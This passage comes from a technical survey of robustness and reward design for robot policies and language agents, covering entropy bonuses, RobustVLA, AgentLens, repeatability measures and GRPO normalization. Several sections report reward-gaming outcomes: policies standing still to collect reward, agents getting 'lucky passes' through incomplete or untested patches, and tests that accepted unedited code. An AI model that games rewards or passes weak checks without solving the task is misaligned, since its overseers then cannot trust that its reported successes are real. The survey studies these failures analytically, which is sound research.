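A policy can also gain robustness from a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability. If it chooses among *n* actions with equal probability, its entropy is ln *n*. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which includes the SAC algorithm, adds entropy to the reward. With a penalty for failure, the policy maximizes

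expected return + α × expected total entropy − penalty × expected risk of failure

where all three totals discount later steps. The parameter α is called the temperature.

Massiani and colleagues explain why this objective can push a policy away from danger. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A policy that takes only viable actions has fewer choices near a hazard. In their grid world, an agent in the open has four actions and can reach an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Next to a cliff, one of the four leads over the edge, so the maximum falls to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Each step beside the cliff can therefore reduce the entropy bonus by up to 0.29α. States one step further out also lose some value, because the policy has to limit moves towards the edge.

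The randomness here is used only during training, so this approach need not conflict with the results of You and colleagues, who improved robustness by penalizing unpredictable actions. After training, the robot uses the policy's mode, its most probable action in each state, so it behaves consistently and still keeps its distance from hazards.

The penalty has to be large enough. For two actions with values *q*₁ and *q*₂, the optimal policy chooses them in the ratio

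exp(*q*₁ ÷ α) : exp(*q*₂ ÷ α)

The policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. If a fatal action is worth 10 less than the best one and the temperature α is 1, the policy chooses it about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the best action. If α is 5 and the gap stays the same, it chooses the fatal action about once for every 7. A higher temperature therefore requires a larger penalty to keep fatal actions equally rare.

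Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any limit above zero, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of every fatal action below that limit. They also prove that the policy's mode is completely safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. The theorem gives no general value for this threshold, which depends on the rewards, the temperature and the discount factor. The threshold rises steeply if failure comes long after the mistake that made it unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a delay of 50 steps, the penalty must be 13 times as large to have the same effect as with no delay.

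One test of the approach used a pendulum that started upright and earned more reward for leaning towards 40°. The motor was too weak to hold it at that angle, and falling past 90° brought a penalty. Policies trained at higher temperatures leaned less and avoided falling under stronger random noise in the motor commands, although training had included no external noise. A simulated one-legged hopper showed the same trend, but it moved more slowly at higher temperatures. At high temperatures, some training runs produced a hopper that stood still, collecting the reward for staying healthy.

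Massiani and colleagues prove that total entropy rises with temperature, but they connect entropy to noise resistance only informally and leave a precise link to future work. Entropy also counts choices instead of measuring the distance to failure. A robot 1 centimetre from a vase could have many viable actions if most of its commands move it only a millimetre.

According to Massiani and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) proved that entropy regularization preserves a high return under certain changes in the reward or in how the environment behaves. However, a policy can keep a high return and still fail more often. If a change in friction raises an arm's failure rate from 1% to 4%, the arm keeps 97% of its pass-or-fail return but fails four times as often.

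### RobustVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, combine training under noise with two penalties on the policy. They start from OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, and train it in simulation with

PPO loss + 0.005 × sensitivity penalty + 0.0005 × update penalty

The sensitivity penalty is the squared gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation, capped at a maximum. It is large when a tiny change in what the robot sees would greatly change the probability of that action. Computing the gradient for every pixel would take too much memory, so the researchers compute it with respect to a compressed representation inside the network. The penalty therefore doesn't directly limit how much rotating an image changes that representation.

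The update penalty is the squared difference between the average actions of the new and old policies in the same situation. Zhang and colleagues call it a smoothness term, but it slows changes in the policy between training updates rather than changes between consecutive movements, so it has little to do with jerk.

They justify both penalties with an upper bound on the return lost compared with an expert:

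loss ≤ constant × (imitation error + total change over all updates + sensitivity × observation error + action noise)

The constant can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step can magnify an error by 5%, 200 steps can magnify it about 17,000 times, while the loss under a pass-or-fail reward can never exceed 1. Other things being equal, the bound is smallest when the policy doesn't change, so it can't explain why training helps. The bound suggests which quantities might matter, but it is weaker evidence of how much they matter.

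One version of the method uses a curriculum that raises the noise when the recent success rate is above 80% and lowers it when the rate is below 60%. The researchers tested both versions on LIBERO with five image disturbances (shifting, rotation, colour changes, blocked areas and erased areas) and three levels of random action noise. They also tested rotation combined with the lowest level of action noise. They mainly compared the method with RIPT-VLA, which trains on a pass-or-fail reward.

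| Average success rate | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image disturbances | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Action noise | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotation and action noise | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

Under action noise, the robot succeeded less often after training on the pass-or-fail reward than after imitation alone. This fits the idea that such training can favour fragile successes, although the difference is only 3 points. Without the curriculum, RobustVLA did better than RIPT-VLA in all three tests, by 1.7, 4.3 and 0.5 points. The curriculum raised the 0.5-point gain to 3.9 points.

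The penalties may not explain all of RobustVLA's advantage over RIPT-VLA. RobustVLA also received ten additional reward terms for matching intermediate goals, making progress and moving smoothly, whereas RIPT-VLA received only the success reward. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether RIPT-VLA trained under the same noise. In a separate test on one group of tasks, removing either penalty lowered success, which suggests that both contribute. A fairer test would give both methods the same rewards and noise, and add the penalties to only one.

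### Disturbances the policy has not met

A designer can rarely predict every disturbance, so training under noise is most valuable if it also helps with unfamiliar ones. There is little evidence that it does. RobustVLA's tests use the same two broad types of disturbance as its training, image changes and action noise. Zhang and colleagues leave external forces and changes in the robot's dynamics to future work.

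Some of the tests may have used stronger action noise than the curriculum training did. With the listed settings, the curriculum starts at zero noise and adds at most 0.02 after each of 12 rounds, so the noise could have reached only 0.22 during training. At a test level of 0.3, the policy trained with the curriculum still did better than RIPT-VLA, but the two succeeded on only 21.8% and 18.8% of attempts, respectively.

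Robustness to one image disturbance also does not reliably predict robustness to another. RobustVLA succeeded on 96.9% of attempts when parts of the image were erased, but on only 42.1% when the image was shifted. GEVRM, an imitation method designed to resist image disturbances, did better with shifted images (46.4%) but much worse with erased ones (63.3%). A designer whose cameras often get knocked out of place would miss this difference by looking only at an average over five disturbances.

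Random errors accumulate more slowly than constant ones. If each of 100 movements has an independent random error of about 1 mm, the errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 10 mm. If a badly calibrated joint adds 1 mm in the same direction every time, the total is 100 mm. A policy that observes its position can correct both kinds of error, but a policy that succeeds under random noise may not correct a constant error. The action-noise tests of Zhang and colleagues and Massiani and colleagues both use noise that averages zero.

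The pendulum results are more encouraging because the policy trained without external noise. But its own random choices of action during training resembled the noise in the test. The experiment doesn't show that the policy would cope with a heavier pendulum or a faulty angle sensor.

Robustness to one disturbance is more likely to carry over to another when both use up the same physical margin. A clearance of 10 cm from a vase protects against a push, a position error and a wider vase, because all three reduce the same distance. This is why Hao's clearance term helped with pillars larger than those in training. Clearance doesn't stop a cup from slipping out of the gripper, however. A designer could check for carry-over by training with pushes and image noise, then testing the finished policy on changes in friction and weight that were kept out of training.

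## Fragile success in software and language agents

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands and editing files. Its success in fixing a bug can be fragile even though nothing can physically slip or collide. A patch may pass only because the tests cover too few inputs. If a patched date function ignores leap years and every test uses a date in March, the patch passes the tests but fails on 29 February. The disturbance here is an unfamiliar input, and the margin is the range of inputs the patch handles correctly.

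The way an agent finds a patch can be fragile even when the patch is correct. An agent that guesses until the tests pass may write the same line an expert would have. That line will keep working, but the agent might not find it next time. A developer needs a good patch only once, so how the agent found it matters less than it would for a robot, which has to repeat its motion for every cup. It matters more when the agent faces the next bug, or when training gives a lucky attempt full credit.

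### Lucky passes

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for weak processes behind successful patches. They collected 2,614 attempts by eight language models at 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which a patch succeeds if it passes the tests. Because their method needs at least five successes per task, they kept only 47 tasks, with 1,136 successes and 679 failures.

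A program labels each step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (testing) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges several successful attempts at the same task into a branching map of known solutions, leaving out the attempt it is about to score. The score is

0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × stage order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

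with every part on a scale from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of steps on the closest known solution that the attempt also took. The stage terms compare the kinds of work and their order, and alignment compares the individual steps. The outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Coherence depends only on the attempt itself:

coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

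Going from editing to testing is a forward move, and going from testing back to reading is a backtrack. An attempt with 12 moves (six forward moves, two backtracks and four blind retries) has a coherence of 0.5, or 50 on the common scale.

Sahoo and colleagues call a success "Ideal" if it scores at least 70 and a "Lucky Pass" if it scores below 47. By this standard, 229 successes were ideal, 785 were solid and 122, or 10.7%, were lucky. They sorted the lucky passes into five types:

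| Type | Number | Share | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 34.4% | repeated attempts until one works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | a partial fix that the tests accept |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | a fix within eight steps, never tested |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | a sound solution unlike the known ones |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | long, unfocused searching |

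Brute-force convergence and incomplete implementation together make up 68% of the total. The brute-force attempts averaged 35.6 steps, and the program counted an average of 19.6 of those as wasted.

The share of successes that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a high success rate of 77.3%, but 18.7% of its successes were lucky. Half of those were short fixes that it never tested.

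### Untidy work and unreliable work

A low score means that an attempt was unusual or disorderly, not necessarily that it was unreliable. Coverage, alignment and the two stage terms make up 65% of the score's weight, and all of them measure resemblance to other successful attempts. In one divergent but valid case, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored only 37 because its route overlapped little with the known ones. Excluding divergent but valid cases lowers the share of lucky passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

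Some of the untidy work also came after the agent had solved the problem. In a task from the Django web framework, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the tests successfully at step 43, then kept exploring until step 100. This used a lot of tokens (2.6 million), but the extra reading doesn't make the fix more fragile.

Incomplete implementations look more like the patch that ignores leap years, but the program identifies them from the recorded steps, mainly by their low overlap with known solutions. Running stricter tests on the 41 patches would show more directly which are wrong.

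One task, from the Requests library, produced 16 of the 122 lucky passes. According to Sahoo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 passed it after 34 steps without editing anything, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script that reproduced the bug but did not change the source file. Either the logs are missing an edit or the tests accepted the original program. If the tests accepted the original program, the success check would be at fault, and labeling the passes lucky would hide that.

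Sahoo and colleagues validate their method by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. A related score, which leaves out the outcome, is higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 76.6% of the time. This is some reason to distrust a low-scoring success, because attempts that look like it often fail. A direct test would be to run the same model on the same task again and see whether it tends to fail.

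If low scores were a sign of luck, successes should score lower on tasks that agents often fail. But in the paper's own check across 47 tasks, the correlation between the failure rate and the average score of the successes was 0.00. GPT-4o also had few lucky passes (4.1%) despite succeeding on only 34.9% of attempts. These averages could hide a relationship within each model, but they don't support using the score as a measure of reliability.

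A researcher could probably settle the question with this data, which contains nearly five attempts per model at each task on average. For each lucky pass, they could calculate how often the same model's other attempts at that task succeeded, then compare the result with the same calculation for ideal passes on tasks of similar difficulty.

### Success in all of *k* attempts

Repeat reliability is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. If task *i* has a success probability of *p*ᵢ, then over *M* tasks

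average success = (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₘ) ÷ *M*

repeat reliability = (*p*₁^*k* + … + *p*ₘ^*k*) ÷ *M*

Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks eight times. They have the same average success rate but very different repeat reliability:

| Agent's success rate | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50 | 50 |
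| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 50% | about 78 | about 22 |
| 50% on every task | 50% | over 99 | fewer than 1 |

A user who can check each answer and try again may prefer the agent in the last row. A company that runs the agent unattended on the same job every night would prefer the one in the first row, as long as that job is in the half at which the agent always succeeds.

With more than *k* attempts, an evaluator can estimate the chance that *k* attempts all succeed by calculating the proportion of possible groups of *k* that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts, 35 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate for *k* = 4 is 50%. Raising the observed success rate of 7/8 to the fourth power gives 59%, but this shortcut overestimates repeat reliability on average.

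For a single task, repeat reliability rises whenever the success probability rises, so it doesn't measure margin separately. It mainly gives more weight to removing the last failures. Raising a task's success rate from 50% to 60% adds only 1.3 percentage points to its eight-attempt reliability, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 57 points. A study has to compare agents with similar average success to show that a method makes success more repeatable and not just more frequent.

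The measure also depends on what varies between attempts. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so repeated attempts can differ. If the model always picks the most probable word and the environment never changes, every attempt is the same, so its repeat reliability equals its average success, even if a single typo in the instructions would make it fail.

### Repeatability in terminal agents

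Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured repeatability directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's recorded work in a command-line terminal. This is supervised learning, so the study changes the training data and involves no reward. They kept only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each recording, then gave the trained agents eight attempts at each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The figures are averages over four such evaluations.

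| Result | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved once or twice | 15 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved all eight times | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The last two columns allow a fair comparison because the number of successful attempts is almost the same. Dang and colleagues call tasks solved only once or twice "fragile", and conclude that the longest recordings shifted success from fragile tasks towards consistent ones. The number of fragile tasks fell from 12 to 9, but the number of tasks solved at least once also fell by three, so both agents solved 17 tasks at least three times. Some fragile tasks may simply have become unsolved. By the strictest measure, success in all eight attempts, the agent trained on 12,000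 tokens was better.

The clearest improvement came from selecting the data. The researchers first trained the model on short recordings, then continued training only on the later sections that this model considered most probable. Compared with using all the 16,000-token recordings, this raised successful attempts from 110 to 126 and tasks solved at least six times from 9 to 14. The gain in repeatability could largely be the same improvement as the rise in average success, since sixteen extra successes would be enough to lift five tasks from three successes to six.

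As with the cup, penalizing untidy work could discourage an agent from recovering from errors. In 82 of the study's 111 successes after training on 12,000 tokens, the agent ran into an error, diagnosed it and recovered. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their score as a reward, but its coherence term penalizes going back from testing to reading, which is often how a programmer finds out why a test failed.

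### Stricter tests for generated programs

Adding harder tests is an obvious remedy when patches pass thin tests. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, using competitive programming, where a program has to give the right answer within a time and memory limit. For example, a program that looks for a matching pair in a list by comparing every pair makes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 numbers and 5 billion for 100,000. The program would pass a small test but run out of time on a large one, so its margin is the largest input it can handle.

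The researchers trained separate policies from the same starting model, each with its own reward:

reward = 1 if the program passes every test with an input length below 10^*k*, otherwise 0

They varied *k* from 2 to 6 and trained another policy that had to pass every test. Each policy learned from a pass-or-fail reward, and only the strictness of the tests differed. They then evaluated all the policies on the complete tests of a separate benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

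On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, but more that gave wrong answers or crashed. The overall share of problems solved stayed almost the same. Stricter rewards seem to have pushed the policies towards faster algorithms that they couldn't always write correctly. In a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the same trade-off already appeared on medium-difficulty problems, which suggests that it arises near the limit of a model's ability.

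The labels can be misleading, because a slow program may also contain a bug that it doesn't reach before time runs out. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run and had a language model judge the ones that still didn't finish. These checks reclassified 5% to 32% of the resource failures as wrong programs, but the trade-off remained.

They could also move along the trade-off without further training. They took the difference between the parameters of the strictly and loosely trained models and added more of it to the strict model, which reduced resource failures further but increased wrong answers. On 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and one such extrapolated model solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. But the share of hard problems solved did not improve.

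The stable average also hid changes in which problems the models solved. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solved by every mixture, 28.5% by none and 47.2% by only some. A designer who looked only at the overall solve rate would miss that a small change to the parameters can make a model fail a problem it had solved.

### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

Rewarding efficiency can also make an agent less reliable. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, compared four rewards for a small language model on a security task with an automatic success check. A round is one response from the model together with the commands it issues. The basic reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. Successful attempts could also earn

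round bonus = 1 − rounds used ÷ 20

cost bonus = 0.1 × (1 − running time ÷ 540 seconds)

with neither bonus ever falling below zero. Every success earned more than every failure, but the round bonus could still make a gamble worthwhile. A method that always succeeds in 15 rounds earns 1.25. One that takes 3 rounds and succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 1.85 − 0.2 = 1.28, so the reward favours it despite the failures. The cost bonus is too small for that. Even if it went entirely to the faster method, it could make up for a loss of at most 5 percentage points from perfect reliability.

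The researchers tested each policy every 100 training steps, with 100 attempts at new versions of the training scenarios, and selected the best checkpoint for each reward. They also counted how many of the ten scenario families the agent solved on every attempt within 60 rounds.

| Reward | Success within 20 rounds, selected checkpoint | Success within 60 rounds, selected checkpoint | Families solved every time | Success within 20 rounds, step 1,000 |
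|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 90% | 6 of 10 | 83% |
| With round bonus | 90% | 90% | 5 of 10 | 75% |
| With cost bonus | 90% | 92% | 7 of 10 | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 87% | 5 of 10 | 79% |

At the end of training, adding the round bonus lowered success on new scenarios by 8 points, with or without the cost bonus. Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus taught a shortcut. Agents trained with it often tried familiar methods in the first round, before seeing any evidence that those methods would work. Success on the training scenarios stayed high with all four rewards, so the harm was visible only on new ones.

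With 100 attempts per result, either 8-point difference alone could be due to chance. Together, they are stronger evidence, with a combined standard error of about 4 points, although that error doesn't include variation between training runs.

The number of families solved every time is a closer measure of repeat reliability. At the selected checkpoints, outcome-only training and the round bonus both led to 90% success within 60 rounds, but outcome-only training led to six fully solved families and the round bonus to five. This difference is too small to show that the bonus made success less repeatable. If each family had ten attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 95% would fail at least once in 40% of families.

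### Rewarding each step of a phone task

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, tried a reward for the quality of a whole attempt. Their agent looks at screenshots of a phone and chooses actions such as clicking, scrolling and typing. It trains on recordings of correct work without operating a live phone. At every step of a recording, the model proposes eight actions. The method links the proposals into eight possible attempts and cuts each one off at its first invalid action. The quality of an attempt is

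average action score + steps completed ÷ steps in the recording + 1 if the task succeeded

A perfect attempt scores 3, while one that is perfect until it goes wrong halfway through scores about 1.5. The method then divides this score among the steps. Only valid actions before the first mistake receive positive rewards, and invalid actions receive negative rewards.

This reward can distinguish between successes because a click, for example, scores lower the further it is from the recorded click. That distance is only a rough guide to margin, because a click in the middle of a button scores poorly if the person in the recording clicked near its edge. The method also treats valid alternative routes as mistakes, much as AgentLens gives low scores to unfamiliar solutions.

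Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary GRPO on the Android Control benchmark, using the same starting model and training settings. On tasks with at least 14 steps, the share of correct steps peaked at about 66% with this reward, compared with 58–60% for GRPO. On tasks with 6 to 13 steps, it reached about 70%, compared with 66–67% for GRPO. Training was also more stable with this reward, whereas GRPO's average action reward collapsed after about 600 updates.

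These gains are in average success per step, and an agent can make them while still completing very few whole tasks. If every step had an independent 66% chance of being correct, an agent would complete only 0.3% of 14-step tasks without a mistake. On AndroidWorld, which tests complete tasks in working apps, the agent succeeded 33.7% of the time. The AndroidWorld comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward because the other agents had different training data. Detailed feedback helped the agent learn long tasks, as it did for the robot trained with DLS, but the results don't show whether successes became more repeatable.

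### Training with faulty tools

Disturbing an agent's tools is the closest software equivalent of pushing a robot arm. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 types of disturbance to 199 tool-use problems, producing 3,522 disturbed versions. Some types add typos or rewrite the instructions, while others add a second tool with the same name or give tools misleading names or descriptions. Others make the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, and test whether the agent responds with a correct call.

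The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and an existing reward for correct tool calls. They left the reward unchanged and replaced the roughly 4,000 clean training problems with disturbed ones. The training data contained no tool errors. The table compares the result with an existing model trained in the same way on clean problems:

| Result | Clean training | Disturbed training |
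|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean problems | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all disturbed problems | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy lost to typos and rewording | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy lost to competing tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Accuracy lost to misleading tool information | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Accuracy lost to tool errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

Average success on clean problems barely changed, so the gain of 5.9 points on disturbed problems is good evidence of greater robustness. The gain came without a margin term, which supports disturbing the training attempts and keeping the reward simple. The reported margins of error cover the choice of test problems but not the variation between training runs.

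Some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar disturbances. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues left misleading tool information out of training, and accuracy on problems that contained it still rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. With such examples included in a training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 30.3%, so a little over a third of the improvement didn't require practice with that disturbance.

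The improvement with tool errors seems to come from persistence. Failures fell from 808 to 702. The agent gave up without making another call about 140 fewer times, but it made about 34 more wrong calls. The test gives full credit for a correct call after any error, even when authorization was refused. In real use, repeating a call after a timeout often makes sense, but repeating one after a refusal may be useless or unwelcome.

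All the models in this benchmark ran at a temperature of 0, meaning that they always chose the most probable next token. The 5.9-point gain therefore measures how well the agent tolerates particular disturbances. It doesn't measure how consistently the agent would solve the same problem if its choices were partly random.

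## Combining a margin term with task success

A designer who has chosen a way to measure margin or quality still has to combine it with task success. Let *S* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let *q* be a quality score between 0 and 1, such as the clearance divided by the largest clearance the robot could need. Four rules cover most of the options:

| Rule | What training maximizes | Main weakness |
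|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | average of *S* + *wq* | failures can earn quality reward |
| Success-only bonus | average of *S*(1 + *wq*) | high quality can make up for lost successes |
| Constraint | success rate, with average quality at least *c* | careful attempts can offset careless ones |
| Strict order | success rate first, then quality among ties | exact ties almost never occur |

### What each rule rewards

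Under a weighted sum, an arm that hardly moves can earn the full *w* for smoothness. Keeping *w* below 1 ensures that every success earns more than every failure, but during training the arm may still earn more by standing still. If an untrained arm succeeds on 10% of its attempts, with an average quality of 0.5, it earns 0.1 + 0.5*w* on average, so standing still earns more once *w* exceeds 0.2. The arm may then stop attempting the task before it has learned it, as happened when Braun and colleagues raised their collision penalty.

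Language models show a similar pattern. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Short answers are easier to learn than correct ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points.

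If the bonus is given only on success, an agent gets no reward for standing still. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2%. *SmoothVLA* uses the same kind of rule for jerk. For language models, *ERR+* (2026) goes slightly further by withholding the bonus from short wrong answers and still penalizing long ones.

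This rule ranks every successful attempt above every failed one, but that ranking doesn't carry over to policies. Suppose a brisk method succeeds 95% of the time with a quality of 0, and a gentle method succeeds 80% of the time with a quality of 1:

brisk: 0.95 × (1 + 0) = 0.95

gentle: 0.80 × (1 + *w*)

The gentle method earns more once *w* exceeds 0.95 ÷ 0.80 − 1 = 0.1875. Under the weighted sum, the threshold is only 0.15 if the gentle method's failures also have perfect quality. In general, with a success-only bonus, a policy can give up a share of its successes as large as *w* ÷ (1 + *w*) without earning less reward. That share is 9% when *w* is 0.1, and keeping it to 1% requires a *w* of about 0.01.

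Some published weights allow a much larger sacrifice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a reward for correct answers of 1 − α × *f*, where *f* rises from 0 to 1 with the answer's length relative to other correct answers, and tries values of α up to 1. With α = 1, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.73, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.27. A method that gives the shorter answers could therefore be right only 37% as often as one that gives the longer answers and still earn the same reward.

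A constraint suits a designer who knows how much quality is enough. If the robot needs 3 cm of clearance, the policy gains nothing by giving up successes for 10 cm. Training usually enforces the constraint by adding the quality score to the reward, with a weight that rises while average quality is too low and falls otherwise. This is still a weighted sum, and it can have the same loophole. Suppose the target quality is 0.7 and a method succeeds on 95% of attempts with a quality of 0.6. If it instead stands still on a quarter of attempts, with a quality of 1 on those, its average quality rises to 0.7 and it still succeeds 71% of the time. This beats a careful method that has a quality of 0.7 every time but succeeds on 70% of attempts. Applying the minimum to each success separately closes the loophole, although a threshold that is too strict can favour luck, as in Russo's example. If no policy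 can reach the target, the weight keeps growing until quality matters far more than success.

A strict order would rank a policy with a 95.1% success rate and no quality above one with a 95.0% success rate and perfect quality. No experiment could apply this exactly, because an estimate from 1,000 attempts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A practical version selects the policy with the highest quality among those whose success rate is within, say, one point of the best. This seems the easiest of the four objectives to justify, because the designer states directly how many successes may be given up for quality.

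Giving the length reward only for correct answers doesn't guarantee that the model maximizes correctness first, although Liu and colleagues claim that it always does. With equal weights, a short correct answer gets a reward of 2 and a long one gets 1, so a method that gives short correct answers 51% of the time gets a higher average reward than one that always gives long correct answers.

### How GRPO undoes a cautious weight

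If the designer chooses the success-only bonus with a weight of 0.1, the brisk method earns 0.95 and the gentle one only 0.88. GRPO can still train the policy to use the gentle method.

Consider four attempts that all succeed, with qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.08. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation about 0.022, so the advantages are

−1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34

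Reducing the weight to 0.001 makes the rewards differ by a hundredth as much, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. The weight matters only when it is so small that the standard deviation is comparable to the tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. In a group with two successes, two failures, and no quality term, each failure has an advantage of −1, so GRPO pushes the policy away from the worst of four successes harder than from one of these failures.

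This can reverse the designer's choice. Suppose the policy uses the brisk and gentle methods equally often and trains in groups of four. In 59% of groups, all four attempts succeed, so only quality can distinguish them. Averaged over all possible groups, a gentle attempt has an advantage of +0.36 and a brisk one −0.36, so the update favours the gentle method even though it fails four times as often and has the lower expected reward. Cutting the weight to 0.001 reduces these averages only to ±0.34.

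In groups of eight, any weight below 1/6 on the quality term gives every success a positive advantage if at least one attempt fails. However, groups with a failure become rarer as the policy improves, and the quality term can then dominate training, as the jerk term in *SmoothVLA* can.

A large quality penalty can give a success a negative advantage even when the group also contains failures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give an example with three correct answers and three wrong ones. A length penalty reduces the rewards of the correct answers to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17. *SmartThinker* (2026) warns of the same effect. A negative advantage isn't necessarily a mistake here, because a reward that strongly favours short answers should make long ones less common. It becomes a problem when training discourages the only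 kind of reasoning that solves a difficult question.

### Dropping the division

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.1, the four successes then have advantages of −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, while a failure in an evenly mixed group has an advantage of about −0.5. The average advantage becomes +0.026 for the brisk method and −0.026 for the gentle one, so the update again favors the method with the higher average reward.

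He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, tested this remedy on a different problem. They wanted a language model to decline a question unless its chance of answering correctly exceeded a target *p* given in the prompt. The reward was

1 for a correct answer

0 for declining

−*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a wrong answer

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 when the target is 50% and 9 when it is 90%. But when a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages independent of the size of the gap between the rewards. A group of wrong answers and refusals therefore gives the same advantages at both targets. Most groups in training contained only one or two different rewards, which helps explain why an earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the target.

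Without the division, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With the division restored, the share of questions declined during training was nearly identical across targets.

The remedy also exposes training to very large penalties. With the reward above, refusal rates fluctuated sharply. Multiplying all rewards by 1 − *p* limits the largest penalty to 1 without changing when the model should answer, but when this scaling was used from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the targets. He and colleagues therefore introduced the scaling gradually during training. A designer who drops the division for a margin term would similarly have to check that one task with unusually large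 rewards doesn't dominate the others.

Dropping the division can also make a useful minor reward too weak. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, the model produced the right format 76.3% of the time. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%. The division exaggerates small quality differences, which had probably helped the model learn the format. Without it, groups whose responses were similarly correct but formatted differently likely had little influence on training.

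### Normalizing success and quality separately

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the division but applies it to each reward before adding them:

advantage = normalized success + *w* × normalized quality

It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch of questions. When all four attempts succeed, the success part is zero and the quality part is *w* times the values above, so a weight of 0.1 gives −0.13, −0.04, +0.04 and +0.13 before rescaling. In the example with two methods, the update switches to the gentle method at a weight of about 0.19 if only successes earn quality reward. The reward itself switches at nearly the same weight, but how closely the two match depends on the success rates and how often the policy uses each method.

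In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. On the AIME problems, when only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% accuracy with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO. With GDPO, 12.3% of its answers were overlong, compared with 29.2% with GRPO. Lowering the length weight under this rule steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the designer could now use the weight to control the trade-off. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that adding rewards before normalizing them lowered accuracy, in a case where the two rewards had very different scales.

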